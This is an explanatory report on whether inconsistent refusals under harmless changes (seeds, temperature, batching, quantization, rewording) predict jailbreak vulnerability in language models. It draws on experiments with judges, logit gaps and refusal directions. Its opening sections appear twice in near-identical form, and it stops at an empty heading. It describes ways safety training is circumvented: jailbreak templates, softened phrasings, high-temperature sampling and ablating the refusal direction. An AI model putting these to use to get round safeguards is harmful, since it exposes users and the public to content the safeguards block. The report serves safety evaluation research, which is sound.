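# Behavioral instability under harmless changes as an early warning of safety failure in language models

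## What the claim says and what it would have to predict

Developers train language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for help with serious harm. But the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, even though nothing relevant to whether it should answer has changed. One hypothesis is that this inconsistency is an early warning, and that a model whose refusals vary under trivial changes may also fail to refuse under untested conditions, especially deliberate attack.

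Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 7 to 12 billion parameters, twenty times each. In one example, a model refused a request for harmful instructions three times, gave a hedged partial answer nine times and answered in full eight times. The twenty runs differed only in a random seed and in a setting called temperature. At the highest temperature in the experiment, changing only the seed altered the verdict at least once in five runs for 12.6 to 23.6 percent of requests, depending on the model. If a tester tries such a request only once, the verdict they record depends on chance.

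An *innocuous perturbation* is a change to the wording, context, sampling or computation of a request that does not affect whether the model should comply. *Instability* is variation in a model's behavior across innocuous perturbations of the same request. *Safety fragility* is the tendency of safety behavior to fail under conditions not yet tested. The claim is that instability, which anyone with access to a model can measure today, predicts safety fragility.

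### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose only two openings are possible, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. The probability of "Sorry" is 88 percent at temperature 1, 73 percent at temperature 2 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a different seed gives a different series of draws. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing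 one at random, which is called greedy decoding.

Each token depends on the ones before it, so a token sampled early can determine the rest of the answer. Refusals are especially likely to be decided in the first few words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

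Refusal can vary more in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B a request about identity theft, fixed the first sentence of its reasoning, and let it continue fifteen times. After one opening sentence, the model refused every time. After another with nearly the same meaning, it scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is full compliance. They picked this request because its outcome varied so much, so the experiment illustrates how a random draw can decide whether a model refuses but doesn't estimate how often that happens.

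### Refusal training, jailbreaks and judges

A language model learns to refuse requests late in its training. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches it to predict text from a huge corpus, and afterward it will continue almost anything. Developers then post-train it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) applied an open recipe to 150 small models. Post-training in that recipe begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, some of which show how to handle harmful requests. Direct preference optimization then uses pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. All of this training adjusts probabilities and does not install a rule that the model must obey. It can also overshoot, making the model refuse harmless requests too (over-refusal).

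A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks are handwritten templates that can be used with any request. Others come from automated search, in which a second model repeatedly revises the prompt or an algorithm uses the target model's token probabilities to guide the search. The usual measure of a jailbreak is its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer.

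When there are tens of thousands of responses, another language model, the *judge*, nearly always decides which ones count as harmful. Larsen's judge sorted each response into refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, instead had their judge decide separately whether the response declines and whether it contains operationally useful harmful content. The judge's instructions can be quite specific, as in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), where one prompt says to treat a disclaimer followed by the harmful content as an answer.

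Simple keyword rules are no substitute because they cannot handle soft refusals or partial assistance, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out. When Zhou and colleagues tried a keyword rule, it marked under 1 percent of responses as unsafe, while the averages from their model judge ranged from 8 to 13 percent.

Model judges can also be unreliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judges differed by about 30 percent on the attack success rate against the same models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognize explicit violence fairly well but bad financial advice poorly.

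Judge errors are a particular problem for research on instability, because they can look exactly like changes in the model. This report calls a change of safety label a *flip* if it occurs between two conditions that should give the same label. The *flip rate* is the share of requests with at least one flip.

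## What the claim says and what it would have to predict

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that generate text. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, but the same model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next, even when nothing relevant to whether it should answer has changed. One hypothesis is that inconsistent refusals under trivial changes are an early warning that the model may also fail to refuse under conditions nobody has tested, especially deliberate attack.

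Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful requests twenty times to each of four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One model refused a request for harmful instructions three times, gave a hedged partial answer nine times and answered in full eight times. The twenty runs differed only in a random seed and in a setting called temperature. At the highest temperature tested, changing only the seed altered the verdict at least once in five runs for 12.6 to 23.6 percent of requests, depending on the model. If a tester tries one of these requests only once, the recorded verdict depends on chance.

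An *innocuous perturbation* is a change to the wording, context, sampling or computation of a request that does not affect whether the model should comply. *Instability* is variation in a model's behavior across innocuous perturbations of the same request. *Safety fragility* is the tendency of safety behavior to fail under conditions not yet tested. The claim is that instability, which anyone with access to a model can measure today, predicts safety fragility.

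### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a reply can open with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a logit of 3 and "Sure" with a logit of 1. The probability of "Sorry" is 88 percent at temperature 1, 73 percent at temperature 2 and 98 percent at temperature 0.5. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a different seed gives a different series of draws. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token instead of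 drawing one, which is called greedy decoding.

Since every token depends on the ones before it, a token sampled early can determine the rest of the answer. Refusals tend to be recognizable from their first words. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I".

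Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which leaves more room for the same request to end in either refusal or compliance. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) took a request about identity theft, fixed the first sentence of the model's reasoning, and let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B continue fifteen times. After one opening sentence, the model refused every time. After another with nearly the same meaning, it complied almost completely, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 is full compliance. They picked this request because its outcome varied so much, so the experiment illustrates that a random draw can decide whether a model refuses but doesn't estimate how often this happens.

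### Refusal training, jailbreaks and judges

Language models learn to refuse late in training. Pretraining, the long first stage, teaches a model to predict text from a huge corpus, and the resulting model will continue almost any text. Developers then post-train it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) applied an open post-training recipe to 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. The recipe starts with fine-tuning on example conversations, some of which show how to handle harmful requests. The next step is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. These steps change how likely the model is to refuse, but they don't install a rule it must obey. They can also overshoot, so that the model refuses harmless requests as well (over-refusal).

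A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are handwritten templates into which any request can be inserted. Others come from automated search, in which a second model repeatedly revises the prompt or an algorithm uses the target model's token probabilities as a guide. Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer.

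When there are tens of thousands of responses, another language model, the *judge*, usually decides what counts as a harmful answer. Larsen's judge sorted each response into refusal, partial help with caveats, or compliance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, had their judge decide separately whether the response declines and whether it contains operationally useful harmful content. The judge's instructions can be quite specific. Under one judge prompt in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a disclaimer followed by the harmful content counts as an answer.

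Simple keyword rules are a poor substitute because they cannot handle soft refusals or partial assistance, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) points out. When Zhou and colleagues tried one, it marked under 1 percent of responses as unsafe, while their model judge gave averages of 8 to 13 percent.

Model judges can also be unreliable. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, two recent judges gave attack success rates that differed by about 30 percent for the same models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges recognize explicit harms such as violence better than they recognize unsafe financial advice.

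Judge errors are a serious problem for research on instability because they can look exactly like changes in the model. A *flip* is a change in the safety label between two conditions that should give the same label. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a manual check of 63 apparent flips from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Only 17 were real changes in behavior. Most of the others were automated scoring errors, caused by things like a refusal being worded differently.

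### Four kinds of harmless change

Sampling is the most familiar source of variation. Howard and colleagues took requests that seven open models had refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten answers to each at temperature 2.0, far above ordinary settings. Depending on the model, 14.5 to 38 percent of those requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Some of the requests were harmless, so these answers were not necessarily harmful.

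Batching is harder to see. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different logits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending one harmless question to the 235-billion-parameter model Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. The rounding matters only where two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), a test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and the two leading logits were within 0.05 of each other at all 62.

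To make a model cheaper to run, an operator may quantize it, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16. Kadadekar judges that this affects behavior much more than batching does and advises operators to check quantization first.

Finally, a request's wording and context can change. Zhou and colleagues paraphrased requests by translating them into another language and back. They also tried a Chinese translation, a mix of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical framing. Across five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 to 13 percent of the 370 requests got a safe response in their original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other version.

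Calling one of these changes harmless means judging that it doesn't affect whether the model should help with the request. This is clearly true of changes to the seed or batch size, since the user has typed the same words. Quantization alters the model itself, but it doesn't give anyone a better reason to receive the harmful answer.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a rewording is harmless. Someone who asks hypothetically how a crime might work may want a general explanation, so a model may be right both to refuse the blunt version and to discuss the hypothetical one. Zhou and colleagues used a judge to check whether each rewording kept the original intent. It passed 92 to 94 percent of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82.4 percent of the hypothetical framings. These figures are approximate because the same judge also scored the responses.

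### Three different predictions

"Instability predicts safety failures" can mean that unstable models are easier to jailbreak than stable ones. It can also mean that, within a single model, attacks will succeed on the requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Or it can mean that a rise in instability after a deployment change, such as quantization or new serving software, shows that safety has weakened. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

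The experiment by Chang and colleagues shows how much the first two can differ. They started from 25 pretraining datasets with three pretraining runs on each, gave every model the same safety training under two seeds, and tested all 150 models, each with a billion parameters, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. *How often* a model failed depended heavily on its data, which accounted for about half the variance between models (with a wide margin of error, 12 to 70 percent). *Which* prompts it failed on depended more on the pretraining run. Two models from the same run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation to 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

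So two models can have similar attack success rates and still fail on noticeably different prompts. In just 27 percent of pairs, the attack template that worked best on one model remained the best after a new pretraining run. A score that ranked models perfectly could still be useless for identifying the requests on which a given model fails. But a correlation near 0.8 means that many prompts are hard or easy for all these models, so a predictor of failing requests has to do better than listing the prompts on which every model fails.

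The deployment question requires comparing the same model before and after the change. A model may be unstable and easy to jailbreak both times, in which case the operator can't learn anything about the change from a high instability score. Batching and precision are also among the perturbations, so a flip between the old setup and the new one directly shows that behavior has changed. The operator still has to predict whether resistance to attack has changed too.

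### What an early warning needs beyond a correlation

Kadadekar uses the phrase "early-warning predictor" for a correlation of 0.909, across 15 models, between the rate at which batching changed a model's output text and the rate at which it flipped safety labels. Both rates describe behavior under batching, not jailbreak success. Some of the correlation is also built in, because an automated scorer can assign a new label only where the text has changed.

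An early warning has to come before the failure. Researchers who measure instability and attack success at the same time can show that the two are correlated, which is useful. But to serve as a warning, an instability score measured at an earlier date, or computed from plain requests alone, must predict failures that appear later or under attacks that weren't used to compute it.

An instability test also has to take less work than looking for the failure directly. Larsen's twenty runs of 876 requests come to 17,520 responses per model. Chang and colleagues' prompt set includes 1,212 prompts built from human-written jailbreak templates, and running each once takes only 1,212 responses. A thorough instability test can therefore take more work than trying a fixed list of known attacks. It looks more efficient when the alternative is running automated attacks that revise their prompts over many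 rounds, and its advantage is greater still for attacks that nobody has invented yet, since no direct test for them exists.

Finally, instability must add information beyond the refusal rate, which every safety evaluation already reports. Within each of Larsen's four models, requests with higher compliance rates were also less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Much of this correlation follows from the definitions, since a request that a model always refuses has no compliance and no instability. Across models, a higher refusal rate did not always mean greater stability. Qwen3 8B refused most often (92.5 percent of responses) but had flips on 27.7 percent of requests, compared with 18.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B, which refused least often (78.5 percent). Four models are too few to show which measure better predicts whether an attack will succeed.

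*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, using ordinary system prompts (background instructions that come before the conversation) to give the models a personality. Plain harmful requests never succeeded, with or without a personality. Yet one of these system prompts raised the success rate of an unchanged jailbreak against Llama-2-7B from 2 to 58 percent. Neither the refusal rate on plain requests nor a count of flips from refusing to complying on those requests would have revealed this weakness. To detect it, a measure of instability would have to record more than whether the model refused or complied, such as how close it came to giving a different answer.

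## Why harmless noise might reveal a weakness to attack

We can picture each request as a point in a space where the model refuses on one side of a boundary and complies on the other. A request's *margin* is its distance from that boundary. Harmless noise moves the request in a random direction, while an attacker deliberately moves it toward the boundary. If the margin is small, either may move the request across, so requests where noise makes the model switch between refusing and complying could be ones where an attack would succeed. Researchers developed this argument for image classifiers, programs that label pictures, because the distance between images is precisely defined.

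### From an error rate to a distance

An image is a list of numbers, one for each color of each pixel. Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and the nearest boundary is flat and lies at distance r. Gaussian noise adds to every number an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can change the label. However many dimensions the image has, that part is a single draw from the same bell curve, and the label flips when it exceeds r. The probability is

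P(flip) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Anyone who has measured the error rate μ can solve for the distance:

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If 1 percent of noisy copies get the wrong label at σ = 0.1, the boundary is about 0.23 away, because 1 percent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. The noise is much longer than that. Its typical length in d dimensions is σ√d, or about 39 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers). An attacker who knows the right direction can change the label with a step less than a hundredth as long, so a classifier that labels 99 percent of noisy copies correctly can still be easy to fool.

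Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) derived this difference between random and worst-case noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. A random direction in d dimensions points only slightly toward the boundary, so reaching it that way takes a step of roughly r√d, where r is the shortest distance to the boundary. An attacker who can choose the best direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions needs a step of about r√(d/m), which is just ten times the minimum when m is 1 percent of d. Noise that is mostly random and slightly adversarial can therefore be dangerous too.

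Fawzi and colleagues compared this prediction with measurements from LeNet on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and from two VGG networks on the larger photographs of ImageNet. For subspaces as small as a hundredth of all dimensions, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted one. Their proof allows some curvature in the boundary, but less as the noise becomes more random. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 750,000 times r. Their rough estimates of curvature met the condition for subspaces of about a thousandth of the dimensions, which is still far more than a single direction.

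### Testing the prediction on images

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested the distance formula directly in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. For each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which a classifier mislabeled 1 percent of noisy copies, then ran an attack to find the nearest image it misclassified. Some classifiers had ordinary training, some had trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 model had trained on adversarial images. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The adversarially trained model departed most from this prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

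The formula can be far off for a single image. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the model classified 0.1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

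Ford and colleagues also used Gaussian noise to test several published defenses that other researchers had already broken. None of these defenses made ImageNet classifiers more accurate under the noise, so a simple noise test would have raised doubts about them before anyone built the attacks that broke them. This is the closest precedent in image research for using instability as an early warning.

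There were exceptions. A model trained adversarially on handwritten digits resisted small attacks better but did no better in noise, because its decision boundary is far from flat. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was only 55 percent accurate under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85 percent for the ordinary model. A test based on contrast would have wrongly ranked the ordinary model as more resistant to attack, so the choice of perturbation matters.

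Ford and colleagues used a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy copies of an image are errors, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The original image may be farther away. If requests behaved similarly, at least half of the harmless variants of a request would lie near one that fails, even where the original wording is safe.

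Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee in the other direction. They replaced a classifier with a vote over noisy copies of the image. If the winning label has probability p above one half, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result of the vote. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. If the boundary is flat, the vote and the original classifier always agree, so the guarantee covers both. If the boundary is curved, the error region may have a thin spike that ends right beside the image. Random noise rarely lands in the spike, so the spike doesn't change the vote, but an attacker can find it. Chatbot users normally get a single answer rather than a vote, so low instability doesn't guarantee that their model is safe.

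### The logit gap

For a refusal, the simplest stand-in for distance is the difference between two logits. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, define the refusal–affirmation logit gap as the highest logit of any refusing token, such as "Sorry", minus the highest logit of any complying token, such as "Certainly", at the first step of the response. If the gap is Δ and the model can open only with one of these two tokens, the softmax formula reduces to

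P(comply) = 1/(1 + exp(Δ/T)).

| Logit gap Δ | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 11.9% |

Drawing a token at temperature T is mathematically the same as adding random noise to the logits, with a spread proportional to T, and picking the token with the highest result. This closely parallels the image case, with Δ in place of r and T in place of σ. The only difference is that the noise in the gap follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one.

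Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful requests, before and after post-training, in three small models. Post-training widened it on 97.5 to 99.8 percent of the requests. The median rose from −3.8 to 1.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 0.8 to 12.7 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 2.4 to 14.8 in Gemma-2-2B. By the formula, the chance of a complying opening at temperature 1 is 18 percent for a gap of 1.5 and about 1 in 330,000 for a gap of 12.7. Sampling therefore provides almost no information about the typical request to Llama-3.2-1B. It can only identify the minority of requests with small gaps, and a request that never flips might have a gap of 8 or 15.

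Li and Liu caution against naively comparing gaps between models, because the scale of the gaps depends on how each model splits text into tokens and on which refusing and complying words are chosen. The boundary argument therefore gives stronger support for ranking requests within one model than for ranking models against each other.

### How far each kind of noise reaches

Under greedy decoding, a perturbation that shifts the gap by at most 0.05 can flip the opening only if the gap was smaller than that. Rounding noise is about this small, judging by the batching test on Qwen2.5-0.5B. At temperature 1, a shift of 0.05 toward compliance raises the chance of complying with a request whose gap is 1 from 26.9 to 27.9 percent, a change few experiments could detect. Rounding can still matter later in a long answer or chain of thought, where there are many near-ties.

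Sampling can produce openings with much larger gaps. Howard and colleagues sampled at temperatures 1 and 1.5 as well as 2. Of the prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused under greedy decoding, the share that received a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten sampled answers rose from 3.2 percent at temperature 1 to 5.9 percent at 1.5 and 15.6 percent at 2. In Qwen2.5-7B it rose only from 17.2 to 25.1 percent over the same range. All seven models moved in the direction the formula predicts. The exact figures are a poor test of the formula because the software discarded very unlikely tokens before sampling, which made some openings with large gaps impossible.

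Rewording a harmful request can expose failures that repeatedly sampling one wording misses. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment with 647 harmful requests to Gemma-4-31B, each written at three levels of explicitness and sampled eight times. The model answered 12 of the bluntest versions at least once, compared with 340 of the most indirect ones. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer one. In 297 of these cases, two graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful when judged against the original request. However, softening a request plausibly pushes the model toward compliance, so it isn't random noise but resembles the partly adversarial noise that Fawzi and colleagues studied.

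An attack also shifts the gap, and it succeeds at the first token if the shift is larger than Δ. If an attack shifts every request by a similar amount, those with the smallest gaps fail first, and instability should predict the failures well. If the shift varies greatly between requests, knowing Δ helps little. Li and Liu found that the kinds of added text that left smaller gaps also had higher attack success rates. This supports using the gap as a measure when the attack text is present, but it doesn't show that the gap on the plain request predicts whether an attack will succeed.

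### The refusal direction

A model also has an internal state that is more like the space of images. As the model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes how to find the part of this state that controls refusal. Subtracting the average activations over harmless prompts from the average over harmful prompts gives the *refusal direction*. If r̂ is this direction scaled to length 1, replacing each activation x with x − (x·r̂)r̂ removes the direction from the model's state. After this change, chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

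Later work found that the effect varies between models. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports an audit in which removing one direction from one model ended all its refusals of harmful requests, and adding a direction made it refuse 99.5 percent of harmless ones. But in two SmolLM2 models, no candidate direction made the model refuse even half of the harmless requests. Li and Liu removed the direction from two Qwen2.5 models without using a jailbreak. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 0 to 60 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 2 to 11 percent in the half-billion-parameter model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request because one direction doesn't capture all of refusal.

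The direction and the logit gap are also not independent measures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Researchers often compute several candidate directions and, as *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) explains, keep the one whose removal most reduces the probability of refusing words at the first token.

A flat boundary separates refused requests from answered ones well in this space. Howard and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model's greedy answer would be a refusal. Its AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. This result makes the idea of a boundary plausible, but a flat boundary can sort most requests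 correctly even if the model's own boundary bends near some of them.

Random pushes to the activations are also much weaker than targeted ones. *Angular Steering* (2025) steers models by rotating their activations within a chosen plane. When the plane was defined by two random directions, five of six models showed little or no effect. *Mood Matters* (2026) found a learned feature that, when amplified, made a model refuse harmful prompts in every grammatical form. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount induced refusal on 18 percent of harmful prompts that were not phrased as commands. The paper attributes this to prompts already close to the refusal threshold, which any push can carry over it. The randomly chosen features were still learned features rather than random directions, which may be why they had more effect than the random planes. A stricter test would vary the size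 of the noise and check whether flips follow Φ(−r/σ).

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Text changes by whole tokens rather than by small numerical amounts, and replacing one token can preserve the meaning or reverse it. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) adapted the voting guarantee to text by counting changed tokens instead of measuring length. They used GPT-4o to detect harmful prompts and averaged its verdicts over copies of each prompt with randomly replaced tokens. On average, the resulting verdict was provably safe against changes to 2.02 tokens. A detector built on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could alter only a region after the request. These guarantees cover the averaged detectors but not a chatbot's own decision to refuse.

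A jailbreak can change far more than two tokens. Attacks on images usually stay close to the original because the attacker wants the change to be invisible, but a jailbreaker can surround a request with pages of new text. The resulting prompt may be so far from the plain request that the boundary nearest to that request no longer matters. In the system-prompt experiment on Llama-2-7B, for instance, plain requests showed no sign of the weakness.

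High instability is a better reason for alarm than low instability is for confidence. If trivial noise flips the model between refusing and answering a request, that request has a small margin, and an attacker should need only a small change to get an answer. If the response never flips, the margin may be large, but a strong attack might still cross it or find a part of the boundary that harmless variants never approach.

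### Beyond the first token

The first token reveals most refusals of plain harmful requests. Li and Liu found that, under greedy decoding, their three models began with a refusal token for 92.1 to 98.8 percent of harmful requests. But how well the opening predicts a refusal depends on which words are measured. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the probability of Llama-3.2-3B opening with "I can't" predicted, with an AUROC of only 0.764, whether its full answer was a refusal.

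A refusing first token is also weak evidence of how the model would behave if an attack got past it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. Newer training can affect later tokens too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at each position. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization and 9.0 with a staged version. Two models with equal gaps at the first token could differ greatly in their ability to recover from an unsafe start.

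Other experiments also suggest that refusal develops over the whole response. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a direction for harmfulness to a multilingual model's activations at one layer. The effect of a single addition vanished before it reached the output, but adding the direction again at every token restored refusals. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in a whole answer over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. Refusing words often appeared among the candidates even when the final answer was unsafe, but they didn't last as long as in safe answers. In LLaDA-8B, they persisted for an average of 7.41 rounds in unsafe answers and 21.28 in safe ones.

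In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the margin at each token of the response, as the average logit of a set of complying words minus that of a set of refusing words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B under three kinds of jailbreak, with 60 harmful requests for each combination of model and jailbreak. The margin before the first token predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed with an AUROC of 0.680. The average margin over the first five tokens gave 0.771, and the time at which refusing words first had the higher average logit gave 0.784. In 40.0 percent of failed jailbreaks, the margin began on the complying side and ended up on the refusing side on average, compared with 7.7 percent of successful ones.

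These gains are modest, since a simple keyword check for refusals scored 0.748. The results also varied widely. For one automated attack on Qwen2.5-7B, the margins predicted success barely better than chance. For the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B, they scored above 0.9, but only five of the 60 attempts succeeded. The margin moved with the refusal direction as expected in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. In the other two, both on Qwen2.5-7B, the relationship was reversed, perhaps because a fixed list of English words suits that model poorly.

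All 720 of these harmful responses came from prompts that already contained a jailbreak. The margins therefore show whether an attack is succeeding a few tokens into the response, early enough to stop a harmful answer. A warning before any attack would have to come from the margin on the same request without the jailbreak.

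## How instability is measured

Most people who test a chatbot cannot see its logits, so they cannot measure a request's margin directly. They can instead send the request many times, have a judge label each response, and count how often each label appears. Researchers have proposed many ways to turn these counts into a measure of instability, some of them for questions with a correct answer. The choice of measure can change which model looks more stable.

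One of Larsen's requests was for a copyrighted passage. In twenty runs of this request, the model refused ten times, helped partially seven times and complied three times.

### Measures for a single request

The simplest measure is the share of responses that agree with the most common one. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled up to 40 chains of thought per question and kept the most frequent final answer. Agreement with that answer correlated strongly with accuracy on a set of math word problems, so they suggested using low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

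Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) applies the same idea to safety labels. If n_c of the N responses have label c, then

SSI = max_c n_c / N.

The example scores 10/20 = 0.50. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, but concedes this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Raising the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the share of requests counted as unstable for Llama-3.1-8B from 6.2 to 17.6 percent.

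The index depends only on the largest group, so ten refusals and ten full answers would also score 0.50. Shannon entropy takes account of every label. If p_c is the share of responses with label c, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ_c p_c log₂ p_c.

The example gives 0.50 + 0.53 + 0.41 = 1.44 bits, compared with 1 bit for the ten-ten split and a maximum of 1.58 bits for three labels. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) calls this quantity Refusal Boundary Entropy and computes it from 25 altered versions of each prompt. Not all of the alterations are harmless, since some resemble jailbreaks and others change how much detail the prompt requests.

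Heverin computes the entropy both for each prompt and for all responses pooled. Only the per-prompt entropy measures instability. If a model always refuses the same half of the prompts and answers the other half, the pooled entropy is 1 bit even though each prompt gets the same label every time.

Another option is to compare responses in pairs. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) uses the probability that two different versions of an input receive the same label:

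P = Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

In the example, the share of pairs that agree is (90 + 42 + 6)/380 = 0.36, so 64 percent disagree. The flip rate is much coarser because it treats a request where one response in twenty differs the same as one where the responses split evenly.

| Measure | 10 refuse, 7 partial, 3 comply | 3 refuse, 7 partial, 10 comply | 19 refuse, 0 partial, 1 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
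| Stability index | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| At least one flip | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairs that disagree | 64% | 64% | 10% |
| Entropy | 1.44 bits | 1.44 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Full compliance | 15% | 50% | 5% |

Flip rates also rise with the number of runs. If a model refuses a request 98 percent of the time and otherwise complies, five runs have a 10 percent chance of containing a flip and twenty runs have a 33 percent chance. Flip rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs.

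Studies also use different denominators. Heverin uses the share of altered prompts that the model did not refuse, which was 4.4 percent for GPT-4o. But 27.7 percent of the original prompts had at least one altered version that GPT-4o did not refuse.

### Measures across wordings

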